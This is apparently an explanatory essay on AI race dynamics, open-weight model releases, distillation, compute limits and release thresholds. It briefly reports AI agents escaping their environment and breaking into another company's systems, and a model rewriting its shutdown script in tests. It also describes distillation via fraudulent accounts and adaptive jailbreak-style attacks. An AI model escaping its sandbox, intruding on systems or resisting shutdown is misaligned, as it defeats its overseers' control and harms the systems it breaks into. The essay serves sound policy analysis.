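Sharing might also reduce enmity between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to do so. But when every team's capability is known, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to enmity. A publication that halves the capability gaps must therefore also halve enmity just to keep the risk at 42%. Publishing a safety technique is more likely to help, because it may build trust without helping a competitor catch up.

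The percentages are not forecasts. Real AI development has had no single finishing line so far, and companies release new models every few months. Safety work also doesn't always slow a company down, since customers want models that do what they are told. The model is most relevant when, as it assumes, being first brings a lasting advantage and a safety measure takes time.

### Why trailing developers open their models

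Neither Bostrom's argument nor the racing model explains why a competitive company would help its competitors by publishing. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Open Source?*, where they model a developer that cares about its progress minus that of its best competitor. Opening its AI model helps the developer progress, because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and want to work for the company. But competitors can also learn from the AI model. The developer gains by opening it if its progress increases by more than that of its best competitor, which may be a different company after the release.

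Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers have progress scores of 100, 90 and 60, and that opening a model adds 8 to its developer's score.

| Who opens | First developer | Second developer | Third developer | Result for the one that opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 90 | 60 | – |
| Third developer | 102 | At most 102 | 68 | Its deficit falls from 40 to 34 |
| First developer | 108 | 110 | Not the best competitor | Its lead of 10 becomes a deficit of 2 |

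The leader already knows most of what it could learn from the third developer, so it gains only 2 and the third developer comes out 6 ahead. But the second developer would learn a great deal from the leader's model. If it gains 20, the leader loses first place by publishing.

The example also shows how an open model from a developer far behind can narrow the gap between the two leaders. If the third developer's release gives the second developer 12, the first two are tied at 102. The third developer still gains 6, so it has no reason to care that its release eliminated the leader's margin for safety work.

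If the release gave the second developer 15 instead, that developer would reach 105 and overtake the leader, and the third would gain only 3 from publishing everything. Mladenovic and colleagues also consider partial openness, such as releasing weights without the training data. If every benefit grew in proportion to how much the third developer released, the third developer would do best to release about 77%. At that point the second developer catches up with the first, and any further release would help the third developer's best competitor more than it helped the third developer.

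Releases in 2026 broadly fit the view that trailing developers are more likely to publish their weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI trail the closed frontier and publish their weights, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed. Habibi likewise finds that companies with larger leads are less likely to open their models.

Some evidence suggests that releasing weights benefits both the developer and its competitors. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. Many people are therefore working on Alibaba's models, though not all of their work will help Alibaba build better ones. Thinking Machines, an American competitor of Moonshot, used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of fine-tuning its own model,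 Inkling.

Other cases fit the model less well. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "the path forward" in 2024, but the company later reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed, then eventually release open versions. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Neither company was ahead of the American leaders, so the model gives no obvious reason for them to stop releasing weights openly. It leaves out revenue, government policy and chief executives' beliefs, all of which affect these decisions.

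The model also omits safety. Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society by adding up everyone's progress, so any release that speeds up the field counts as a benefit. If Bostrom is right, some of that progress makes a disaster more likely. Their model is therefore useful for predicting who will publish, but not for judging whether governments should encourage publication.

### Catching up by distillation

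Distillation lets a developer learn from a closed model without its weights. The developer sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the best answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) describes a small example that Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models.

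Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

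Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3, a fully open American model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens of example answers at a similar stage. Lambert thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

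Opinions differ widely on how much distillation explains.

| Source | Estimate of its importance |
|---|---|
| Three US security agencies, September 2026 | "The core, not merely a supplement" of how six Chinese developers build models |
| A US official who spoke to Reuters | The main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap |
| Amodei, in the statement from Anthropic | Can bring China within a few months of the US frontier, but not level with it |
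| Epoch AI | Perhaps a several-fold saving in computing, but probably not tenfold |
| Toner | Some benefit, but unlikely to be the only or even the main factor |
| Two people familiar with Chinese developers | One factor among several, including engineering and algorithms |

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the agencies' advisory, which details who collected answers from which models. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations. Evidence that a company collected billions of tokens doesn't show how much those tokens improved its model, and Toner warned senators against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

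Epoch AI makes the most careful attempt to measure the benefit of distillation, though it calls its evidence patchy. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. One with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a maths test, where R1 scored 97.3%, and 62.1% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 33.8% on the science questions. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill with very little computing, but more is lost when the new model is small or the subject is broad. If distillation saved a developer four-fifths of the computing it needed, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to twofold, but Epoch AI describes the saving as "several-fold", which could easily mean less than fivefold.

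A student model can also learn only so much by imitation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, explains that developers mostly use distilled answers to give a model a starting point, and that the big gains then come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The student has to attempt those problems itself, which takes a lot of computing. Beren works at Zyphra, which distils models, so the account draws on experience, but the company also has an interest in the practice. A student also can't copy answers that its teacher refuses to give, and The Decoder suggests this is why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits.

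Distillation weakens the case that keeping weights closed protects a developer's lead, because competitors can buy access to a closed model and train on its outputs. But publishing the weights helps competitors more. They don't need fraudulent accounts, the developer can't cut them off, and they can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. Lambert notes that developers generally can't get these probabilities from a closed model, although the original form of distillation relied on them.

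The two routes can also work together. A company can distil a closed model and publish the result, and competitors can then build on the published model to narrow the closed developer's lead without distilling its model themselves. Moonshot's alleged use of Claude and Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 show how such a chain could form, though nobody has measured how much of Claude's ability reached Inkling.

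The surest way to prevent this is to keep the best model for internal use or selected customers. That would protect the leader's time for safety work, but most people would have to use weaker models, and outsiders would know less about what the strongest models can do.

### Whether free models calm the race

Some people expect openness to make the race less intense. If a good model is free, the winner can't charge as much for a better one, so companies and investors have less reason to hurry.

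Free models reduce the profit from leading the race, but they can also make it more costly to slow down. Suppose customers would pay up to $100 for the leader's model and value the best free model at $90. The leader can then charge only about $10 more than the free model costs to run. If the leader stops improving its model for a few months and the free model catches up, that $10 premium disappears. Without free competition, the leader could have stopped improving its model and still charged a high price. Free models may therefore discourage companies from entering the race while pushing those already in it to move faster.

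Profit is also only one reason to race. A government that wants military superiority doesn't need to sell its models. Releasing an older model for free does nothing to reassure a country that fears how its rival will use future ones.

Bostrom proposed a more promising version of the idea, in which developers could rely on sharing in the benefits of advanced AI even if somebody else built it first. They would then have less reason to put speed before safety, and in the racing model this would reduce enmity. But competitors have to believe that the winner will keep its promise to share, and Meta's changes of plan show how easily a company can reconsider. Bostrom suggested that developers could own shares in each other or run joint research projects. Either could give competitors a stake in the winner's success without anyone publishing work that would help them catch up.

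Openness could also slow the race by reducing investment. A company that can't profit from its discoveries has less reason to pay for research, and economists have long argued that some monopoly profit encourages innovation. But Bostrom points out that companies also invest in open research to attract talented staff, keep up with their field and sell related products. He concludes that a general rule requiring openness might speed up or slow down progress, while a single developer's choice to share basic research would probably speed it up.

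There is little sign in spending so far that open models have slowed the race between developers. The American data-centre boom continued after DeepSeek released R1, and by April 2026 it was larger, according to Epoch AI, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Investment might have been even higher without open models, so this doesn't rule out a small effect. But companies that could afford computing on this scale still paid for it, even though they expected free competitors to be only months behind.

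## How openness affects efforts to slow development

An agreement or a law could slow all the developers in a close race together, so that none would fall behind by taking time for safety work. This is easier under three conditions:

1. Few developers can train the most capable models, so few have to agree or obey.
2. Training needs something scarce that inspectors can watch, which at present means specialised chips.
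3. The developers that slow down are far enough ahead to lose some time without being overtaken.

The argument against openness is that released weights and published methods weaken all of these conditions. Anthropic named similar conditions in 2026, when it proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. It thought a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes the company's warning that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up".

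### Actors, chips and leads

Publishing methods does more than releasing weights to increase the number of frontier developers who would have to agree to slow down. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it and fine-tune it, but needs a large data centre to train a better model from scratch. A company that already has the chips can use published methods to skip experiments that its competitors paid for.

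AI chips are fairly easy to monitor. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, at $40,000 and explains why hundreds of smaller chips are a poor substitute. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to MIRI's proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

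Monitoring training can't stop people from running a model that somebody has already trained and published. If merely running that model proved dangerous, officials would have to find every server able to run it. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before such a model exists, partly because controls on running models would be more invasive.

Publishing weights or methods also lets competitors close in, which leaves the leader less time to spend on caution.

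### How better methods weaken a limit on training

Many proposals would limit the computation a developer may use to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

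A limit on computation weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *k* times the limit today will fit under it after log *k* ÷ log *g* years. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that *g* is about 3. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the limit would fit under it after about 2.1 years.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Model needing 4 times the limit, like R1 | Model needing 10 times | Model needing 100 times |
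|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Threefold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 0.6 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

The 2.5-fold rate is roughly how fast image recognition improved between 2012 and 2022. The tenfold rate is invented, but AI systems that do AI research could raise the real rate.

Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep pace, but they would soon have to look for very small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched in 4.2 years with 10²² FLOP, which the same sixteen chips can perform in about a week. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but one with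 fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to 1.8 years of progress at a threefold improvement per year. Another discovery of that size would immediately bring a model like R1 under the limit.

Publishing these improvements helps countries outside the agreement and anyone with hidden chips. If only inspected companies know a method, inspectors can watch what they do with it. If secrecy slowed the improvement available to uninspected developers from threefold to twofold a year, they would take 3.3 years instead of 2.1 to bring a model that needs ten times the limit down to it.

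However, the threefold trend might not continue during a slowdown. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a method works in large models, so a limit on training would also slow the discovery of better methods. The estimate of 2.1 years is therefore somewhat pessimistic if most of the world obeys the limit.

### Restricting research and its publication

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research as well as training, because better methods could otherwise undo the limit on training. The restrictions would cover research into ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training outside monitored data centres, and better AI chips. An international body would class such work as either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "banned". Countries that joined could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific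 uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes itself as only an illustration, since its authors know little about international law.

Under MIRI's draft, each country would need an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI.

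The nearest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996, which is a less encouraging precedent because people now rely on cryptography whenever they shop online.

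The first difficulty is enforcement, since an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so cutting off funding and publication would stop much of the work. This is plausible for people, but less so for AI models. In August 2025, according to the draft, models were not obviously able to advance the field much themselves. A year later, Willison reported that OpenAI had used its Sol model to cut its serving costs by 20% and that Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a very small model. The draft would restrict the design of better AI chips, but K3's weights are public, so people can run it privately, and interviewing researchers won't reveal what a private copy is doing.

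The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict freedom of inquiry. The body that defines banned research could later change the definition, so researchers might not know whether a project would still be legal when they finished it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the agreement's powers. They think an unrestrained race would be worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer their agreement to such a race, but it doesn't rule out milder restrictions.

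The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours nearly the opposite policy in *AI 2040*, its plan for an agreement between the United States and China. The plan would make almost all AI research public while keeping the weights secure. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that publication would make it easier to check compliance with the agreement, bring more people into the discussion of safety, and discourage companies from looking for better methods, since their competitors would get the results too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises other parts of the plan but welcomes this one, arguing that the public can't understand what is happening in AI without open, reproducible science.

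Publishing methods can support a slowdown if governments control nearly all the chips. Without that control, publishing helps whoever is training in secret. The AI Futures Project is less keen on the United States publishing everything unilaterally, and suggests a narrower rule under which American companies would devote a share of their computing, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish almost all the code and results. A company that used this computing to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

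### Attempts to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, four days after the open letter in favour of open weights, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI also accepted that the world might one day need to pace AI, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

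OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development that summer after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for such pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

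Anthropic slowed down on its own without such a framework. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

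Anthropic's delay in starting training may barely postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can still find better methods and use them when training starts.

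Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Open weights make it harder to sustain long waiting periods before companies can use new models. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, so a company under a nine-month rule would have to use weaker models than its unregulated competitors could download. The company would probably still have more chips than those competitors, but the rule would become harder to defend with each new open-weight release.

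### Whether restraint lets open-weight rivals catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Open weights make this worry more serious, because if Chinese developers caught up with a paused American frontier and kept publishing their weights, anyone with enough hardware could use equally capable models.

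But Chinese developers would also slow down if American ones did. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead at four to eight months, yet thinks Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take around six months. American publication therefore shrinks the lead before a halt, but it also means competitors who have relied on American discoveries will progress more slowly once there are no new ones.

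Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to be decisive. If it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it should reduce Anthropic's lead in those capabilities by about the same amount, even though six weeks is 17% to 35% of a lead of four to eight months. Anthropic might still lose customers if its next model comes out late.

People also disagree about whether a year would be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk from superintelligent AI very small, which probably requires an agreement with China. If he is right, the agreement has to cover Chinese open-weight developers as well.

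Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, instead proposes slowing the race with a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Other companies could then host a new model from the day it came out, leaving its developer with less income to spend on the next one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that free models pose little threat to frontier investment as long as customers will pay for better ones. That argument wouldn't apply under Gold's law, because the best public models would be free too.

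The main weakness of his proposal is that it exempts internal models. A company could keep its best model private and use it to develop the next, so the race would continue where outsiders see the least of it. Meanwhile, nobody could withdraw the models that companies had offered to the public.

### The reply that open weights are not the immediate problem

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that a slowdown needs no ban on open weights. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models, but shares many of the fears behind the case against openness. The most urgent danger, in this account, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can control the result. Preventing it requires governments to stop frontier development. Open models aren't yet capable enough to improve themselves like this, and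 smaller laboratories lack the enormous computing power that the research and training would take.

This argument is largely right about what a limit on training has to cover. A government could forbid Moonshot to train models above a certain size and still let it publish smaller ones. But the argument is only about self-improvement, so it gives no reason to think that published models are safe from misuse. Published methods would also remain a problem, because they would let developers do more and more within the limit.

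The evidence on whether open models will stay behind is mixed. danielms thinks the gap between open models and the ones that companies use internally is probably widening. Mozilla's figures suggest that the gap between open and closed public models is narrowing. The best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, but that length has been doubling faster for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The trends may not continue, and Mozilla's figures leave out unreleased models, which matter most for self-improvement.

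A successful halt that covered only American companies would undermine the reply, because open models would catch up in about a year, by the AI Futures Project's estimate. Their developers could then move past the old frontier, so governments would have to bring them under the same limit first.

The reply also depends on self-improvement continuing to need vast computing power. If it takes 100,000 chips today and methods improve threefold each year, it would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. Scattered computers would take longer to become a danger. If they started at 0.1% of frontier scale, they would need a thousandfold improvement to match one of today's frontier training runs. That would take 6.3 years at the same rate, or less if people also connected more computers.

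A halt to frontier training would come too late if a developer had already published the weights of a model that could do most AI research. People could still run copies of it on chips that inspectors hadn't found and use them to look for cheaper ways to train the next model. Governments would therefore have to stop the release of the weights as well.

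## When releasing weights becomes unacceptable

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants developers to publish the weights of every model or of none. The companies behind the open letter concede that open weights carry distinct risks, and Amodei welcomes open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Developers and governments therefore need a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish.

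A *relative* limit allows a release that is at most slightly more dangerous than what people can already download. An *absolute* limit, or red line, forbids publishing any model above a certain level of danger, whatever other developers have released. A *conditional* limit moves up or down with society's ability to cope with the harm. Policies usually combine these limits.

### Relative limits

A relative limit allows a release if its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from models already available, is small enough. It doesn't block releases that change nothing, but each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk from the most dangerous model already available. Ten successive releases that each use the full allowance would comply with the rule but raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and twenty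 would raise it by about 165%.

Ten such releases raise the annual chance of a catastrophe from open models by 60%, so how much they matter depends on how high that chance already is. They raise a 0.1% chance to 0.16%, and a 10% chance to 16%.

Removing the 5% allowance doesn't fully solve the problem, because safety tests are inexact. If the tests underestimate each new model's danger by 5%, the risk grows just as fast under a rule that permits no increase. Random errors also push the baseline up, since the models that wrongly pass are the ones whose danger the tests underestimated. A single careless developer can also raise the baseline by publishing a model twice as dangerous as any before, because the rule then lets everyone else match it.

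Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable by itself, and they want developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change. A firmer remedy would compare every model with what people could download on one fixed date, and limit the total increase in risk since then. If the limit were 20%, three releases that each raised risk by 5% would raise it by 16% in total, and the rule would block a fourth because it would bring the increase to 22%. However, this would really be an absolute limit, because the baseline would no longer move with each release.

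### Red lines

A red line might forbid publishing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a virus known to cause pandemics. The line does not move when another developer makes a mistake. Tse and colleagues take both their red lines and their "yellow lines" from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Red lines describe unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are warning signs that a developer should strengthen its precautions before a model reaches a red line.

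The drawback of a red line is that it can stop a release that would add almost no risk. Suppose anyone can already download three models beyond the line, and a fourth laboratory has trained one just like them. If it withholds the model, a hospital that would have preferred it loses that option, while an attacker uses one of the other three. The rule also penalises the careful laboratory and leaves its customers to the three laboratories that crossed the line.

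An exception for models that only match one whose weights are already public seems sensible, but it would have to be narrow. Two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in biology, so the developer has to compare them in the area of concern, with their safeguards removed and after fine-tuning. Even an equally capable model can add some risk if it is cheaper to run and lets an attacker try more often. The exception also means that once one developer crosses the red line, others can release models that are equally capable. That is a serious weakness if other developers are waiting for an excuse to release, though by then much of the harm from the first release may be unavoidable.

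American developers have used both absolute and relative limits. OpenAI's advisers applied an absolute limit to gpt-oss by asking whether even a maliciously fine-tuned version reached the company's "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI's researchers also compared it with existing open models, which is a relative test. Meta's framework of February 2025 ruled out releasing a model that would give significant help towards a catastrophic attack. It called for a halt to development if a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. "Uniquely" adds a relative test, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another public model already makes possible.

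Meta later compared its coding model with gpt-oss, which made OpenAI's release part of Meta's baseline. According to Meta, the coding model added no biological capability, so the baseline did not rise that time. But a developer whose tests had missed a small increase could make the same argument.

### Limits that depend on society's defences

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI is an unusually detailed attempt to define the conditions under which releasing weights becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions.

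| Dimension | What the developer has to judge | How open weights change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model will run, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, from a bank to a private project |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without extra safeguards | The developer has to count what a well-resourced attacker could add by fine-tuning |
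| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too, but have to adapt faster than attackers |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model would lead 100 people a year to try to order the DNA for a dangerous virus. If suppliers' checks stop 80% of them, 20 get the DNA, but if the checks improve to stop 99%, only one does.

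Tse and colleagues also explain why the threshold for treating an ability as dangerous should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. A host's safeguards can stop some misuse before it causes harm. If they stop nine out of ten dangerous uses, a hosted model could lead to ten times as many dangerous attempts as an open-weight one without causing more harm, but if they stop only half, it could lead to only twice as many. The difference between the two thresholds should therefore depend on how well hosted safeguards work.

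Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 suggest that the provider's guardrails help but leave a good deal of risk. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, and most in biology.

The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights if the risk from likely modified versions is also acceptable. It should release a yellow model in stages, release it only to selected users, or host it while deciding whether to release the weights. It should suspend the release of a red model until the model has been evaluated again. If a published model later turns out to be red, the developer can't withdraw it, so hosts, defenders and others have to limit the damage.

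The main difficulty is applying this. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and give no formula or numerical limit. Resilience is especially hard to judge because it varies between countries and released weights spread to all of them. Strict checks on DNA orders in one country do little good if an attacker can order from a supplier in another. A developer that wants to publish also has a reason to be optimistic about other people's defences.

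Part of the framework also has the problem of a moving baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. But the closed frontier keeps rising, so a model well below it next year may be more capable than any model today. Lighter measures are reasonable for hacking ability if defenders have used the better models to fix their software. They are much less reasonable for the ability to guide someone through making a pathogen, which doesn't become safer because a closed model can do it better.

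### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on releasing models. The company remains committed to open weights, but it now judges each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

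For each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, then places it in one of three tiers. The model's overall ranking doesn't affect these placements. The table follows the accounts in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
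|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | DeepSeek analyses how close the model is to a red line, applies safeguards that preferably last after release, and considers a staged release; its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line; the committee approves |

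Requiring DeepSeek to test its model without the hosted safeguards is sensible, but those tests would reveal less than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did unless DeepSeek also fine-tunes the model as an attacker would.

The tiers set relative limits, and the red lines, which apply from L2 upwards, are absolute. Using both avoids the worst faults of each. A model weaker than one already available doesn't need a red-line analysis, but a model can't pass merely because a competitor's is slightly weaker. According to 程, DeepSeek also records what each release adds and its cumulative contribution to risk, so its assessors should notice if small increases are adding up.

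But a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports scores on CyberGym, the test of finding known software flaws, of 83.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 80.0 for Kimi K3, 84.5 for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for the best closed model. Judged on this test alone, DeepSeek's model would have moved from L2 to L1 in hacking when Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights.

The level also depends on which test is used. GLM-5.3 would have been L3 on CyberGym because it beat every closed model in the comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model builds attacks, it scored 54.4 against 78.0 for the best closed model, which would have made it L2. Both tests concern hacking, so judging each risk area separately doesn't settle which level applies. Someone at DeepSeek has to decide which ability counts most. For hacking, that should probably be building attacks, since defenders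 also need to find flaws.

A low tier doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Concordia AI found the dangerous capabilities of V4 Pro 0813 to be below those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested, which would put the model in L1. Yet the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the tests without guardrails. The ordinary assessments therefore have to examine carefully what a model tends to do, or the policy could approve a model that is weaker than its competitors but more likely to resist shutdown.

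Much of the policy depends on the judgement of DeepSeek's own staff. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to 刘. They come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee invites outside experts when it sees a need. The people who evaluate a model work independently of those who release it. That is a useful precaution, but outsiders who suspect that the committee chose too small a margin have little evidence to check.

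### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had already faced a decision of this kind when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that Z.AI planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, while selected security partners got access in controlled settings. Z.AI also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. It acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would have no control over how people modified or used the model.

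According to eWeek, Concordia AI researcher Gabriel Wagner said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI later wrote together cites the release as an example of good practice.

On 17 August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded with a warning that linked to Z.AI's announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him as saying that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman was not a neutral critic, because OpenAI competes with Z.AI and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. But he had also just seen how much damage capable hacking models can do.

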